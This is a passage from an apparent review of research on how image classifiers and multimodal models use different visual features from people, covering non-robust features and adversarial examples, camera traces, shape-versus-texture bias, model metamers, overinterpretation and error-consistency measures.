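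The experiment also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the pictures with moved labels. The types that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. This is what one would expect if the networks all tend to pick up the same faint features.

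Medical images contain such features too. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label version of the experiment on five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on the altered images scored 81.62% at recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would score 50%, and 59.24% at classifying tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%.

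Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. On unaltered tissue slides, the ordinary network scored 88.55% and the adversarially trained one 76.08%. When the researchers degraded the slides with blur, noise, compression and other changes, the ordinary network fell to 24.89% and the adversarially trained one to 45.78%. The order reversed in this way for four of the five image sets, all except the chest X-rays. In those four sets, the non-robust features mostly behaved like shortcuts. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the degradation was artificial, so the results may differ for full-size scans from another hospital.

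### Features, bugs or copies

The experiments show that some adversarial examples contain useful features, but not that all do. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made some that don't by altering pictures so that one network gave a wrong answer while ten others, which differed only in their random starting weights, still gave the right one. These pictures fooled the target network about 99% of the time but newly trained networks only 0.8% or 1.7% of the time, depending on how Nakkiran limited the size of the change. Under the same two limits, standard adversarial examples fooled newly trained networks 52.1% and 82.5% of the time, respectively.

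Nakkiran then repeated the training with labels shifted by one class. The new networks classified less than 3% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% and 33.2% for networks trained on standard adversarial examples. The alterations in Nakkiran's images exploited quirks of a single network and carried no information about cats or birds.

Such quirks can arise even in data with no faint patterns to learn. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule for this task could withstand very large changes to the pixels. But once the network had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, changing each pixel by 0.01, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart, reversed its answer for almost every test picture. When Nakkiran stopped training early, the network was robust.

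In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had never claimed adversarial examples can't be bugs, only that fixing the bugs will not be enough, because a bug-free model would still use predictive features that small changes can reverse. They also took Nakkiran's result as support, since a new network could learn nothing useful from the alterations that failed to fool other networks.

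Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned what networks learn from the mislabelled pictures. Wallace trained a network briefly, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures with their wrong labels scored 49.7% on normal photographs. In another test, a network that could read handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a new network trained only on those pictures and labels could read 91% of real digits. The wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so Wallace regards the original experiment as an indirect way of copying one network into another.

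Engstrom and colleagues accept that copying takes place but say that the new network copies features. If the first network tends to call green pictures frogs, a second network trained on its errors will learn to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. They add that Nakkiran's pictures also had labels that matched a network's answers, yet new networks learned nothing useful from them. This is a good answer to the claim that copying explains everything. But Wallace's result does show that success with wrong labels doesn't prove that the useful features are invisible, because a green background is easy to see. The evidence that they are invisible comes from the original experiment, where the only part of the picture that fitted the new label was an alteration too small to notice.

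In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything except learning from labels. They trained networks on two sets of pictures, one with only robust features and the other with only non-robust ones, using four methods. One method was ordinary classification. In the other three, which used no labels, the network learned to match two versions of the same picture, fill in hidden parts of a picture, or remove noise from it. A simple classifier then labeled the pictures using what each network had learned.

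For each method, Li and colleagues divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy the method achieved with normal pictures. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that help with one way of learning but are of little use for others. This fits the earlier explanation of why children learn shapes, since a visual system with many tasks has less use for a pattern that helps with only one. It doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who claimed only that these features help with classification. Li and colleagues took their non-robust features from networks trained with labels, which may favour learning with labels.

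By 2026, researchers were asking how often adversarial examples use features of the data and how often they are bugs. Crawford and colleagues tested whether alterations that fooled one network also changed the answers of four others, which differed from it only in their random starting weights. They counted an alteration as using features of the data if it changed the other networks' answers, and as a bug if it didn't. The smallest successful alterations were often bugs, while larger ones mostly used non-robust features.

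Crawford and colleagues' method assumes that whatever similar networks share comes from the data, but a second test supports it. They flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered pictures slightly. Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those designed not to fool other networks went back to the correct one. The researchers think the two kinds probably lie on a spectrum.

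*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another. The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training removes non-robust features partly because they cause harmful interference, and that removing them reduces superposition.

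Non-robust features can also cause errors on unaltered inputs. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test photographs on which adversarially trained models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features that point to the wrong class.

### Whether people respond to the same alterations

Some evidence suggests that people are not completely blind to these patterns. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested whether alterations designed to mislead a network also affect people who see the pictures only briefly. Most participants were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. As a control, the researchers flipped each alteration before adding it to the picture, which kept the amount of noise the same but broke the match between the alteration and the picture. The comparison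 suggested that people were responding to the pattern itself and not just to the added noise. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also reported that such alterations influence people.

The effect is weak, and its meaning is uncertain. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) points out that the alterations in the 2018 experiment were large enough to see, and that it needed more controls to rule out ordinary distortions such as blur. Borji adds that misleading a network takes very little effort, unlike making a good visual illusion for people, which takes skill.

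Studies have produced conflicting results on whether people and networks label adversarial images the same way. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably anticipate a machine's answers for many kinds of image, including ones that look like television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement was weak and depended on the choice of images and answer options. Agreement fell almost to chance when the experiments controlled for these choices. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

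A few alterations do change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes two altered pictures that an audience misclassified in the same way as a model. One was a house altered to make the model classify it as a road. Each pixel had changed by at most about 3% of its range, a limit that standard tests assume is too small to affect people. The evidence is thin, since there were only two pictures and a short list of possible answers, but it shows that a fixed limit on pixel changes doesn't guarantee that people will see no difference. People seem to be slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that can completely reverse a network's answer.

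### Traces of the camera

It is usually hard to tell what a non-robust feature consists of or how it got into the data. Traces left by cameras and image file formats are easier to explain. JPEG compression, for example, shrinks a file by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint marks in the pixels. Lenses, sensors and exposure settings also leave marks.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, 2025) looked for traces of how a picture was processed in the output of 47 visual encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other software to use. They compressed each ImageNet picture at one of six JPEG settings and trained a simple classifier to identify the setting from the encoder's numbers alone. With some encoders, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

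They also tested whether a classifier could identify from the numbers which of nine manufacturers had made the camera. They covered 95% of each picture so that its subject would not give the answer away. Guessing would be right 11% of the time, but the classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained on pictures and their captions, and more than 30% with some.

These traces can outweigh the content of a picture. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject in a collection. Every encoder did worse when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder that was otherwise nearly perfect fell below 85%, because it sometimes rated a different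 subject taken with the same type of camera as more similar than the same subject taken with the other type.

Ramos and colleagues couldn't identify the cause with certainty. Several of the same researchers, at the Czech Technical University in Prague and the University of Osaka, later found in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) that people photograph and process different subjects differently. For example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. A trace of the camera's settings in an image therefore helps predict its subject, and models learn to use it during training as they would any other shortcut.

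To test this explanation, the researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and varied how many pictures in the class had that setting. The more pictures in a class shared its setting, the more the compression affected the network's answers. When the link between setting and class was strong, the network became less accurate on the original test pictures but more accurate on test pictures with the same link. It also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, although the researchers had changed only the compression.

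In the original ImageNet, the link between compression and class is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network trained on it was only mildly sensitive to compression. The link between camera settings and subject is stronger in a large collection of captioned web photographs, at 0.255. When Stojnić and colleagues selected photographs to strengthen that link further, the camera interfered more with recognition in networks trained on those photographs.

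Blurring pictures, changing their colours and turning some of them grey during training reduced sensitivity to these traces. It also raised a network's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, which suggests that the network had partly relied on the traces instead of features that work more widely. But sensitivity to the traces can help networks recognise AI-generated pictures. The networks that Stojnić and colleagues had trained on data with strong links between compression and class were noticeably better at telling generated pictures from real photographs.

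## Shape, texture and the information models ignore

People can see an object's outline, its surface and how its parts fit together, though not the traces that a camera leaves in the pixels. Models use this visible information differently from people and ignore some of it. The best-known evidence is the cat with elephant skin, which comes from a cue-conflict experiment, where each picture's shape points to one answer and its texture to another.

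### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. An animal's texture was typically a patch of its skin or fur. Bottles and clocks have no distinctive surface, so the researchers used pictures of many bottles or many clocks side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study recognised. They then made five hybrids for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and excluded the 80 whose two categories matched from the comparison.

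Ten people classified the hybrids. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by visual noise that interrupted processing. The participants then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people nearly always chose the shape, while ResNet-50 did so about a fifth of the time. The other three networks, also trained on ImageNet, favoured texture too. AlexNet chose the shape 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2% and VGG-16 17.2%.

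Two more groups of ten people saw the same pictures, but one was told to go by shape and the other by texture. The shape group answered almost exactly as the original group had. The texture group still often chose the shape, so people seem to use shape by default and find it hard to ignore.

These percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested their own ResNet-50 on the hybrids. Its answer matched the texture in 48.4% of them, the shape in 11.7% and neither in 39.9%. Texture answers outnumbered shape answers by about four to one, but they made up fewer than half of all answers.

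### Why networks came to favour texture

Local detail is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only squares of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate distant squares to one another. The right category was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. They then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly kept the shapes but made the textures useless for classification. When both networks were trained and tested on the repainted pictures, the restricted network's score fell to 10.0% and ResNet-50's fell to 79.0%.

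The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures classified by shape in 81% of cue conflicts, up from 22%, so the network's design does not force it to favour texture over shape. It was also more robust to most kinds of distortion, though not to blur. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a version trained on both sets and then again on the originals reached 76.7%.

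Hermann and colleagues confirmed that networks can learn shape readily. They trained two networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter, and both learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. They traced part of the preference for texture to a routine training step in which software cuts a random piece from each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of the image, and enlarges that piece. A small piece of a dog photograph still shows fur but not the dog's outline. When they cropped every photograph around its centre instead, ResNet-50 chose the shape 28.4% of the time, up from 19.5%.

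Distorting the colours, blurring the pictures and adding noise also helped. In the table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape choices in cue conflicts | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
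| Changes applied to more pictures | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Without any repainted pictures, the last network chose shape more often than texture, but it lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs. Changes to the network's design had less effect. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system chose shape between 14.9% and 36.7% of the time, about the same range as other networks.

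Hermann and colleagues also tested whether networks that classified images by texture still contained information about shape. They trained a simple classifier on the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which comes before the layers that produce the answer. The classifier identified a hybrid's shape 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Shape was harder to recover from the later layers. AlexNet had therefore extracted a good deal of information about shape that its answers did not reflect.

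### Three objections and a different test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues challenged the experiment itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are the family of models that includes ResNet-50. They build up their response to a picture from small neighbouring regions.

One objection is that the software that makes the hybrids copies colours and pieces of outline as well as texture, so a network that labels a chair-textured boat "chair" may be responding to bits of a chair's contour. Another is that the texture fills the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. This gives texture an advantage in a network that adds up evidence from every part of the picture. A third is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have nudged them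 towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preferring a feature from relying on it. A driver who trusts the satnav over the road signs when they disagree may still manage well without the satnav. A network might likewise follow texture when it conflicts with shape, because texture is more conspicuous in those images, but lose little accuracy on ordinary photographs when texture is removed. Conflict tests also compare only shape and texture, leaving out colour.

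They instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the squares. Shuffling nine large squares disturbs an object's overall layout (global shape), while shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up parts such as a head or a wheel (local shape). They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning the picture grey.

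They checked these methods on 800 photographs. The filter reduced their texture measures to about 52% of the original values and their shape measures to about 80%. Shuffling 36 squares left the texture measures unchanged and reduced the shape measures to about 18%.

Twenty people then classified photographs from the same kind of 16 categories, again after seeing each for a fifth of a second. They saw only one version of each photograph, so they could not recognise a shuffled picture from its original. They answered by clicking on words listed alphabetically instead of icons, and they could also answer that a picture was not clear. The networks classified the same pictures. The table shows how much of its accuracy on the original photographs each observer kept on the altered versions.

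| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet, another CNN | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

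The standard ResNet50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without strong texture but almost three-quarters when the researchers broke up local shape. With better training, the same design kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape was broken up. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, came closest to people on every measure except colour, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. Modern training did not help every design, since EfficientNet kept even less of its accuracy than the standard ResNet50 when the squares were small.

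Burgert and colleagues' scoring rule made some networks seem less like people than they were. It counted an answer as right only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 50%. When they instead took the most probable category as the network's answer, the standard ResNet50 kept 36% of its accuracy with local shape disrupted, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, about as much as people did.

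### Natural, medical and satellite images

The method needs no hybrids, so it also works on images where a conflict between shape and texture would make little sense. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 on five datasets each of natural photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial images.

On natural photographs, the networks depended most on local shape. On most of the medical sets, removing colour reduced accuracy the most, which fits the role of colour in judging skin and stained tissue. Chest X-rays were an exception because they are already grey. The satellite networks also depended on colour, and they depended more on texture than the others did, probably because fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline.

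A model that relies mainly on shape is therefore not always better. People who interpret stained tissue slides or aerial photographs also need colour and texture, so training a network to ignore them could remove a core feature. Burgert and colleagues did not test people on these images, so their results show how the networks differ between fields but not how they compare with pathologists or map-makers.

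### How much of the texture claim survives

The original result still holds. When shape and texture conflict, standard networks trained on ImageNet follow texture far more often than people do. But that result does not show that these networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture. Each of the 36 shuffled squares kept its fur, feathers or metal, so a network that needed only texture should have recognised the shuffled images well, but the standard ResNet50 did not.

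Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call the pieces of bottle in a hybrid local shape. On either description, the network relies on small pieces of the picture and makes less use of the whole than people do. In 2018, Baker and colleagues had similarly found that networks could encode short pieces of edge and the relations between them, but not how these pieces form a whole object.

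The 80% figure probably understates how much texture matters, because the filter removed only about half of the texture and telling cats from trucks takes little fine detail. When Burgert and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include many breeds of dog, the network kept on average 62% of its accuracy with texture weakened and 24% with local shape disrupted. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the categories, but the loss from weaker texture was nearly twice as large as in the simpler task.

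Shuffling also creates sharp lines where the squares meet, and these can lower a network's score even if the shape is intact. To measure this effect, the researchers drew the lines of a 64-square grid on unshuffled pictures. The standard ResNet50 scored 54% on these and 7% on the shuffled ones, so the lines could explain about half of the drop caused by shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% and 35%, so most of its drop came from moving the squares.

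Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that features overlap and that no filter removes one without affecting the others. They add that some networks may have done well because their training included image changes similar to those in the test, and that a test with brief glimpses and 16 categories does not capture the full range of human vision.

### How the parts fit together

People kept 96% of their accuracy when the researchers cut each image into nine large squares and shuffled them, probably because a single square often showed enough of an object to identify it. The test is therefore weak evidence of how people or models use the arrangement of parts.

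Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested the role of arrangement more directly in 2022. They used pictures called Frankensteins, which have the right local features in the wrong places. According to Doshi and colleagues, Baker and Elder cut an object's silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the lower half and rejoined the pieces. The Frankensteins confused people but not the networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*. The networks did better than people only because they were insensitive to the misplaced parts.

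Doshi and colleagues point out that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that black silhouettes may hide subtle differences. Their own test avoids both problems by using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 patches, such as a wolf and an elephant. They tested 86 networks and found that choosing shape over texture is a different ability from using the arrangement of parts.

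A network can choose shape more often in a cue conflict because it has become better at using shape or because it has become worse at using texture. Training on repainted pictures, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the strongest responses in each layer all made networks choose shape more often, but none of them improved scores on the rearranged patches much. Across all the networks, differences in one measure accounted for only about 41% of the differences in the other.

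The best networks on this test had learned from captions or from unlabelled pictures, and all of them were transformers. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and combines information from them using an operation called attention. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in one of these networks, one layer at a time. The score fell sharply when each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, especially when the restriction was in a middle layer, but hardly changed when each patch could draw only on more distant ones. The network therefore needed to compare distant parts of the picture, which fits the idea that it recognised the whole arrangement. A network limited to small regions scored about as well as guessing.

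### Pictures that are the same only to a model

Anything that recognises objects must treat some different inputs alike. A person can identify a bear from the front or the side, in sunlight or in shade. Researchers call a system invariant to a change in its input if its internal response or answer stays the same. Models also need invariances, but training does not ensure that these match people's.

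Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, devised a way to show which differences between pictures a network ignores. They recorded how one stage of a network responded to a natural picture, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise picture until that stage responded to it almost exactly as it had to the natural one. Each stage of these networks receives its input from earlier stages, so once the responses match at one stage, they match at all later stages too, and the network gives both pictures the same label.

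A model metamer is an input that looks completely different to people from another input but gets the same response from the model, which makes it roughly the reverse of an adversarial example. The name comes from the term for colours that look identical although they consist of different wavelengths.

If a network disregarded only what people disregard, people would still see a bear in the metamer of a bear. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages, where a network has discarded little information, looked much like the original pictures. People recognized fewer metamers from later stages, and did little better than guessing at the last stage, where many metamers looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks tested, including some trained on very large collections. Networks trained without labels gave similar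 results, as did two speech networks, whose metamers people heard as noise instead of words.

A preference for texture does not explain the result. Networks trained on the repainted ImageNet pictures produced metamers that were just as hard for people to recognise. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, while training with random alterations of the same size did not. Even with adversarial training, people recognised metamers from late stages much less well than natural pictures.

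Resistance to attack does not seem to explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that withstood attacks better did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. In the McGovern Institute's account of the study, Feather says the researchers do not know why this training has such a large effect.

Other networks usually failed to recognise a network's metamers too. Many of the invariances are therefore specific to one network and not required by the task, much like Nakkiran's adversarial examples that fooled only one network. In practice, a second network might help detect problematic inputs that the first one accepts.

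A camera is unlikely to record a picture like these, so metamers do not predict how often a model will fail in use. They do show that a network can be accurate on photographs while discarding information that people need to recognise the object. Even a network whose metamers people could recognise might lack some invariances that people have, and might fail on an ordinary change that people hardly notice.

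### Confident answers from a few pixels

Carter and colleagues approached the same problem by taking information away from real photographs. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020), they asked how few pixels a network needs to stay confident in its answer. Their method masks pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the network's confidence least. It looks for a minimal set of pixels S for which

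f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S replaced by an average value, f_c is the probability the network gives to its original answer c, and τ is the required confidence, such as 0.99.

On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 1,024 pixels, networks needed fewer than 5% of the pixels on average, or about 50 scattered dots, to reach 99% confidence. The researchers then reduced every test picture to the 5% of its pixels that mattered most to the network. One network classified 92.48% of these correctly, compared with 92.52% of whole pictures, and two other types of network also lost less than half a percentage point. Four people who saw 100 such pictures got 19.2% right, compared with roughly 94% for whole pictures.

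Carter and colleagues use the term "overinterpretation" for when a classifier treats parts of a picture that mean nothing to people as strong evidence for a class. Unlike the pixels in an adversarial example, the pixels in these parts are exactly as the camera recorded them.

To find out whether the dots contained a real signal, the researchers trained new networks only on pictures reduced in this way. These networks classified 92.5% to 95.0% of the reduced test pictures correctly. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the original network had selected the pixels that best supported its own answer. Their positions may therefore reveal that answer, much as Wallace's wrong labels carried information about the network that produced them. Training networks on a random 5% of pixels avoids this problem. Those networks scored 50% to 54%, about five times the rate of guessing, so a few pixels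 carry a useful signal, but not enough for an accurate classifier.

The ImageNet results are easier to interpret. On average, the network needed only 9% of a picture to be 90% confident, and those pixels were often near the edges instead of on the object. They showed the plate and the table for a pizza, the bamboo for a giant panda, and the sky for a traffic light. People can see all of these features, which are shortcuts of the same kind as the grass behind a cow.

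Overinterpretation also seems to be linked to errors. On CIFAR-10, wrong answers depended on fewer pixels than right ones, even though the networks were less confident when they were wrong, and lower confidence would normally mean that they needed more pixels. Averaging the answers of several networks increased the number of pixels needed and improved accuracy. Removing a random fifth of the pixels from every picture, in both training and testing, also increased the number needed. For one network, this lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged ones from 69.4% to 75.5%. An adversarially trained network still overinterpreted its input.

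These results make it harder to check a model by looking at an attribution map. If a network depends on scattered dots, an accurate map will look like nonsense. A method that produces sensible-looking maps may be showing people what they expect instead of what the network used.

### Multimodal models on clinical tests of vision

Most of these networks choose from a fixed list of labels. Multimodal models, such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, accept both pictures and text and can answer questions about what a picture shows, so researchers can give them the tests that neurologists use with patients.

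A team at the University of Auckland did this in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 tests totalling 1,586 trials. Twenty-nine of the tests came from clinical or research batteries and 22 from a collection based on psychology experiments. The human scores came from published norms for 24 tests and from 60 online participants for the other 27. Most of the pictures could not have been in the models' training data, because the researchers had generated them or scanned them from test books that are not available online.

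Clinicians usually call a score a deficit when it is more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy adults. By this standard, GPT-4o and Claude each had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests that allowed the comparison, and Gemini had them on 16. GPT-4o and Claude each scored above the healthy range on one test, and Gemini on two. The three models had similar strengths and weaknesses.

The three models were good at naming objects, even when shown only outlines or silhouettes. The networks of 2018 did much worse than people on such pictures, so missing texture was no longer a serious obstacle. But the models did badly at comparing the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles, matching unfamiliar blobs, and separating overlapping shapes. On two tests with partly hidden shapes, all three scored below chance.

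This pattern is very unusual in people. Katherine Storrs, the senior author, says in Inside Government's *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision* (2026) that a person with these results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty interpreting shapes and patterns. Such patients usually have trouble recognising objects as well. In extremely rare cases, described in a few reports, people recognise real objects but cannot identify simple geometric shapes.

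Storrs suggests the cause may be the training data, which contain many named objects but few captions that give a line's exact position or length. The Auckland paper also cites research on open models in which the part that processes pictures captured such relations well enough, but the part that produces text made poor use of them. If that is right, these models resemble AlexNet, which contained information about shape that its answers did not reflect.

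The tested models did have these deficits, but the results are a poor guide to current models. The tests ran between August and November 2024, and all three companies have since replaced those models with much more capable ones. The clinical threshold is also strict on tests where nearly all healthy adults score close to the maximum, because even a modest shortfall counts as a deficit.

More recent work suggests that some of the gap closes with more training data. Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, tested image networks, including versions of CLIP, on three tasks. The first compared which four-sided figures people and networks treated as alike. The best networks' results correlated with people's at close to 0.9, compared with 0.68 for a model built on explicit rules about parallel sides and right angles. The amount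 of training data mattered most, and the number of parameters had almost no effect. Networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection did worse than the rule-based model, while all those trained on the largest collection did better.

The comparison favours the networks somewhat, because Pajot and colleagues used the layer of each network that agreed best with people. The best networks also did better than a rule-based model at predicting how people remember a wider range of geometric shapes. They still did worse than people on the third task, matching photographs with drawings made of simple shapes, such as a fish drawn as an ellipse and a triangle.

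## Measuring the mismatch and training it away

Researchers measure feature mismatch by comparing which pictures people and models get wrong, which parts of a picture they rely on, and which pictures they treat as similar. A model can move closer to people on one of these measures while staying far from them on another, so it matters which one a remedy improves.

### Errors on the same pictures

Two observers can be equally accurate but make errors on entirely different pictures. Error consistency measures how much two observers' errors fall on the same items, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracies alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, which researchers in psychology and medicine use to check whether two raters agree.

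If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of the pictures:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share on which they actually were both right or both wrong, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means the errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and 1 means the observers err on exactly the same pictures. A negative value means they share fewer errors than chance predicts.

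Suppose a person and a model each classify 90% of 1,000 pictures correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 85% instead, κ is 0.03 divided by 0.18, or about 0.17. Each makes 100 errors, and they share only 25, compared with the 10 expected by chance. The person correctly classifies the other 75 pictures that the model gets wrong.

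Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared people with 16 networks trained on ImageNet. On line drawings and on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, error consistency between people and networks was close to zero. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not make more human-like errors on the line drawings. A network modelled on the primate visual system behaved much like ResNet-50. These networks are old, but in 2026 Xu and colleagues still found a gap between people and newer models.

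κ records only whether each answer is right, so a person who calls a cat a dog counts as agreeing with a model that calls it a truck. It also can't reach 1 when the two observers differ in accuracy. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, which caps agreement at 79% and κ at 0.56. Even a high κ wouldn't prove that two observers use the same features, since different procedures can produce the same answers, as two different sorting programs can.

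Models trained on human labels still make different errors from people. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) used 13 methods to train models on CIFAR-10 pictures that crowd workers had labelled, mistakes included. The models scored between 84.5% and 90.0% on other pictures, while the workers scored about 82%. The models tended to share more errors with one another than with people, even when they had different designs or had learned from different workers' labels. The workers were also more accurate than the models on pictures where the models had low confidence. Some pictures were hard for both, since the models did worse on those that people took a long time to label.

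### What an attribution map shows

Error consistency can show that two observers differ, but not which features are responsible. To identify those features, researchers often use attribution maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. They can make such a map by hiding parts of an image and recording how the output changes, but the effect of hiding one part depends on which other parts are visible.

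Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging each part's effect over the possible combinations of the other parts. An invented network that detects kimonos gives "kimono" a probability of 0.1 when both the garment and the wearer's face are hidden, 0.6 when only the garment is visible, 0.5 when only the face is visible, and 0.9 when both are. Adding the garment raises the probability by 0.5 if the face is hidden and by 0.4 if it is visible, so the garment's Shapley value is 0.45. The same calculation gives the face 0.35, and the two values add up to the total rise of 0.8. A picture with 50 parts has more than a thousand trillion combinations, so in practice software has to estimate the values, often with a method called SHAP.

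*Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used SHAP to compare the image regions that people and networks relied on. The study took 300 ImageNet photographs that three networks all classified correctly and divided each into 50 segments. Crowd workers saw each photograph with its label and clicked on the segments that helped them identify the object, the most important first. SHAP ranked the same segments by their importance to each network. For photographs that were easy to recognise, people had also picked about 89% of the five segments that mattered most to Inception-V3, and 43% of those that mattered most to VGG19, an older network.

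The researchers then tested how useful each ranking was. Other workers saw a photograph one segment at a time, in the order that either people or a network had ranked them, and tried to name the object. In all, 377 workers took part in the two stages.

| Source of the order | Photographs recognised within five segments | Photographs recognised in total |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33 | 217 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 62 | 222 |
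| Inception-V3 | 21 | 236 |
| VGG19 | 16 | 244 |

Viewers gave the fewest correct answers overall with the order of segments that people chose, and the most with the order from VGG19, the least human-like network. People had mostly picked segments of the object itself. For a kimono, they picked the garment, while the networks also picked the faces and hands of the women wearing it, which helped later viewers identify the kimono. The human order worked better for a boathouse, where people picked the building and the networks picked sky, river and grass.

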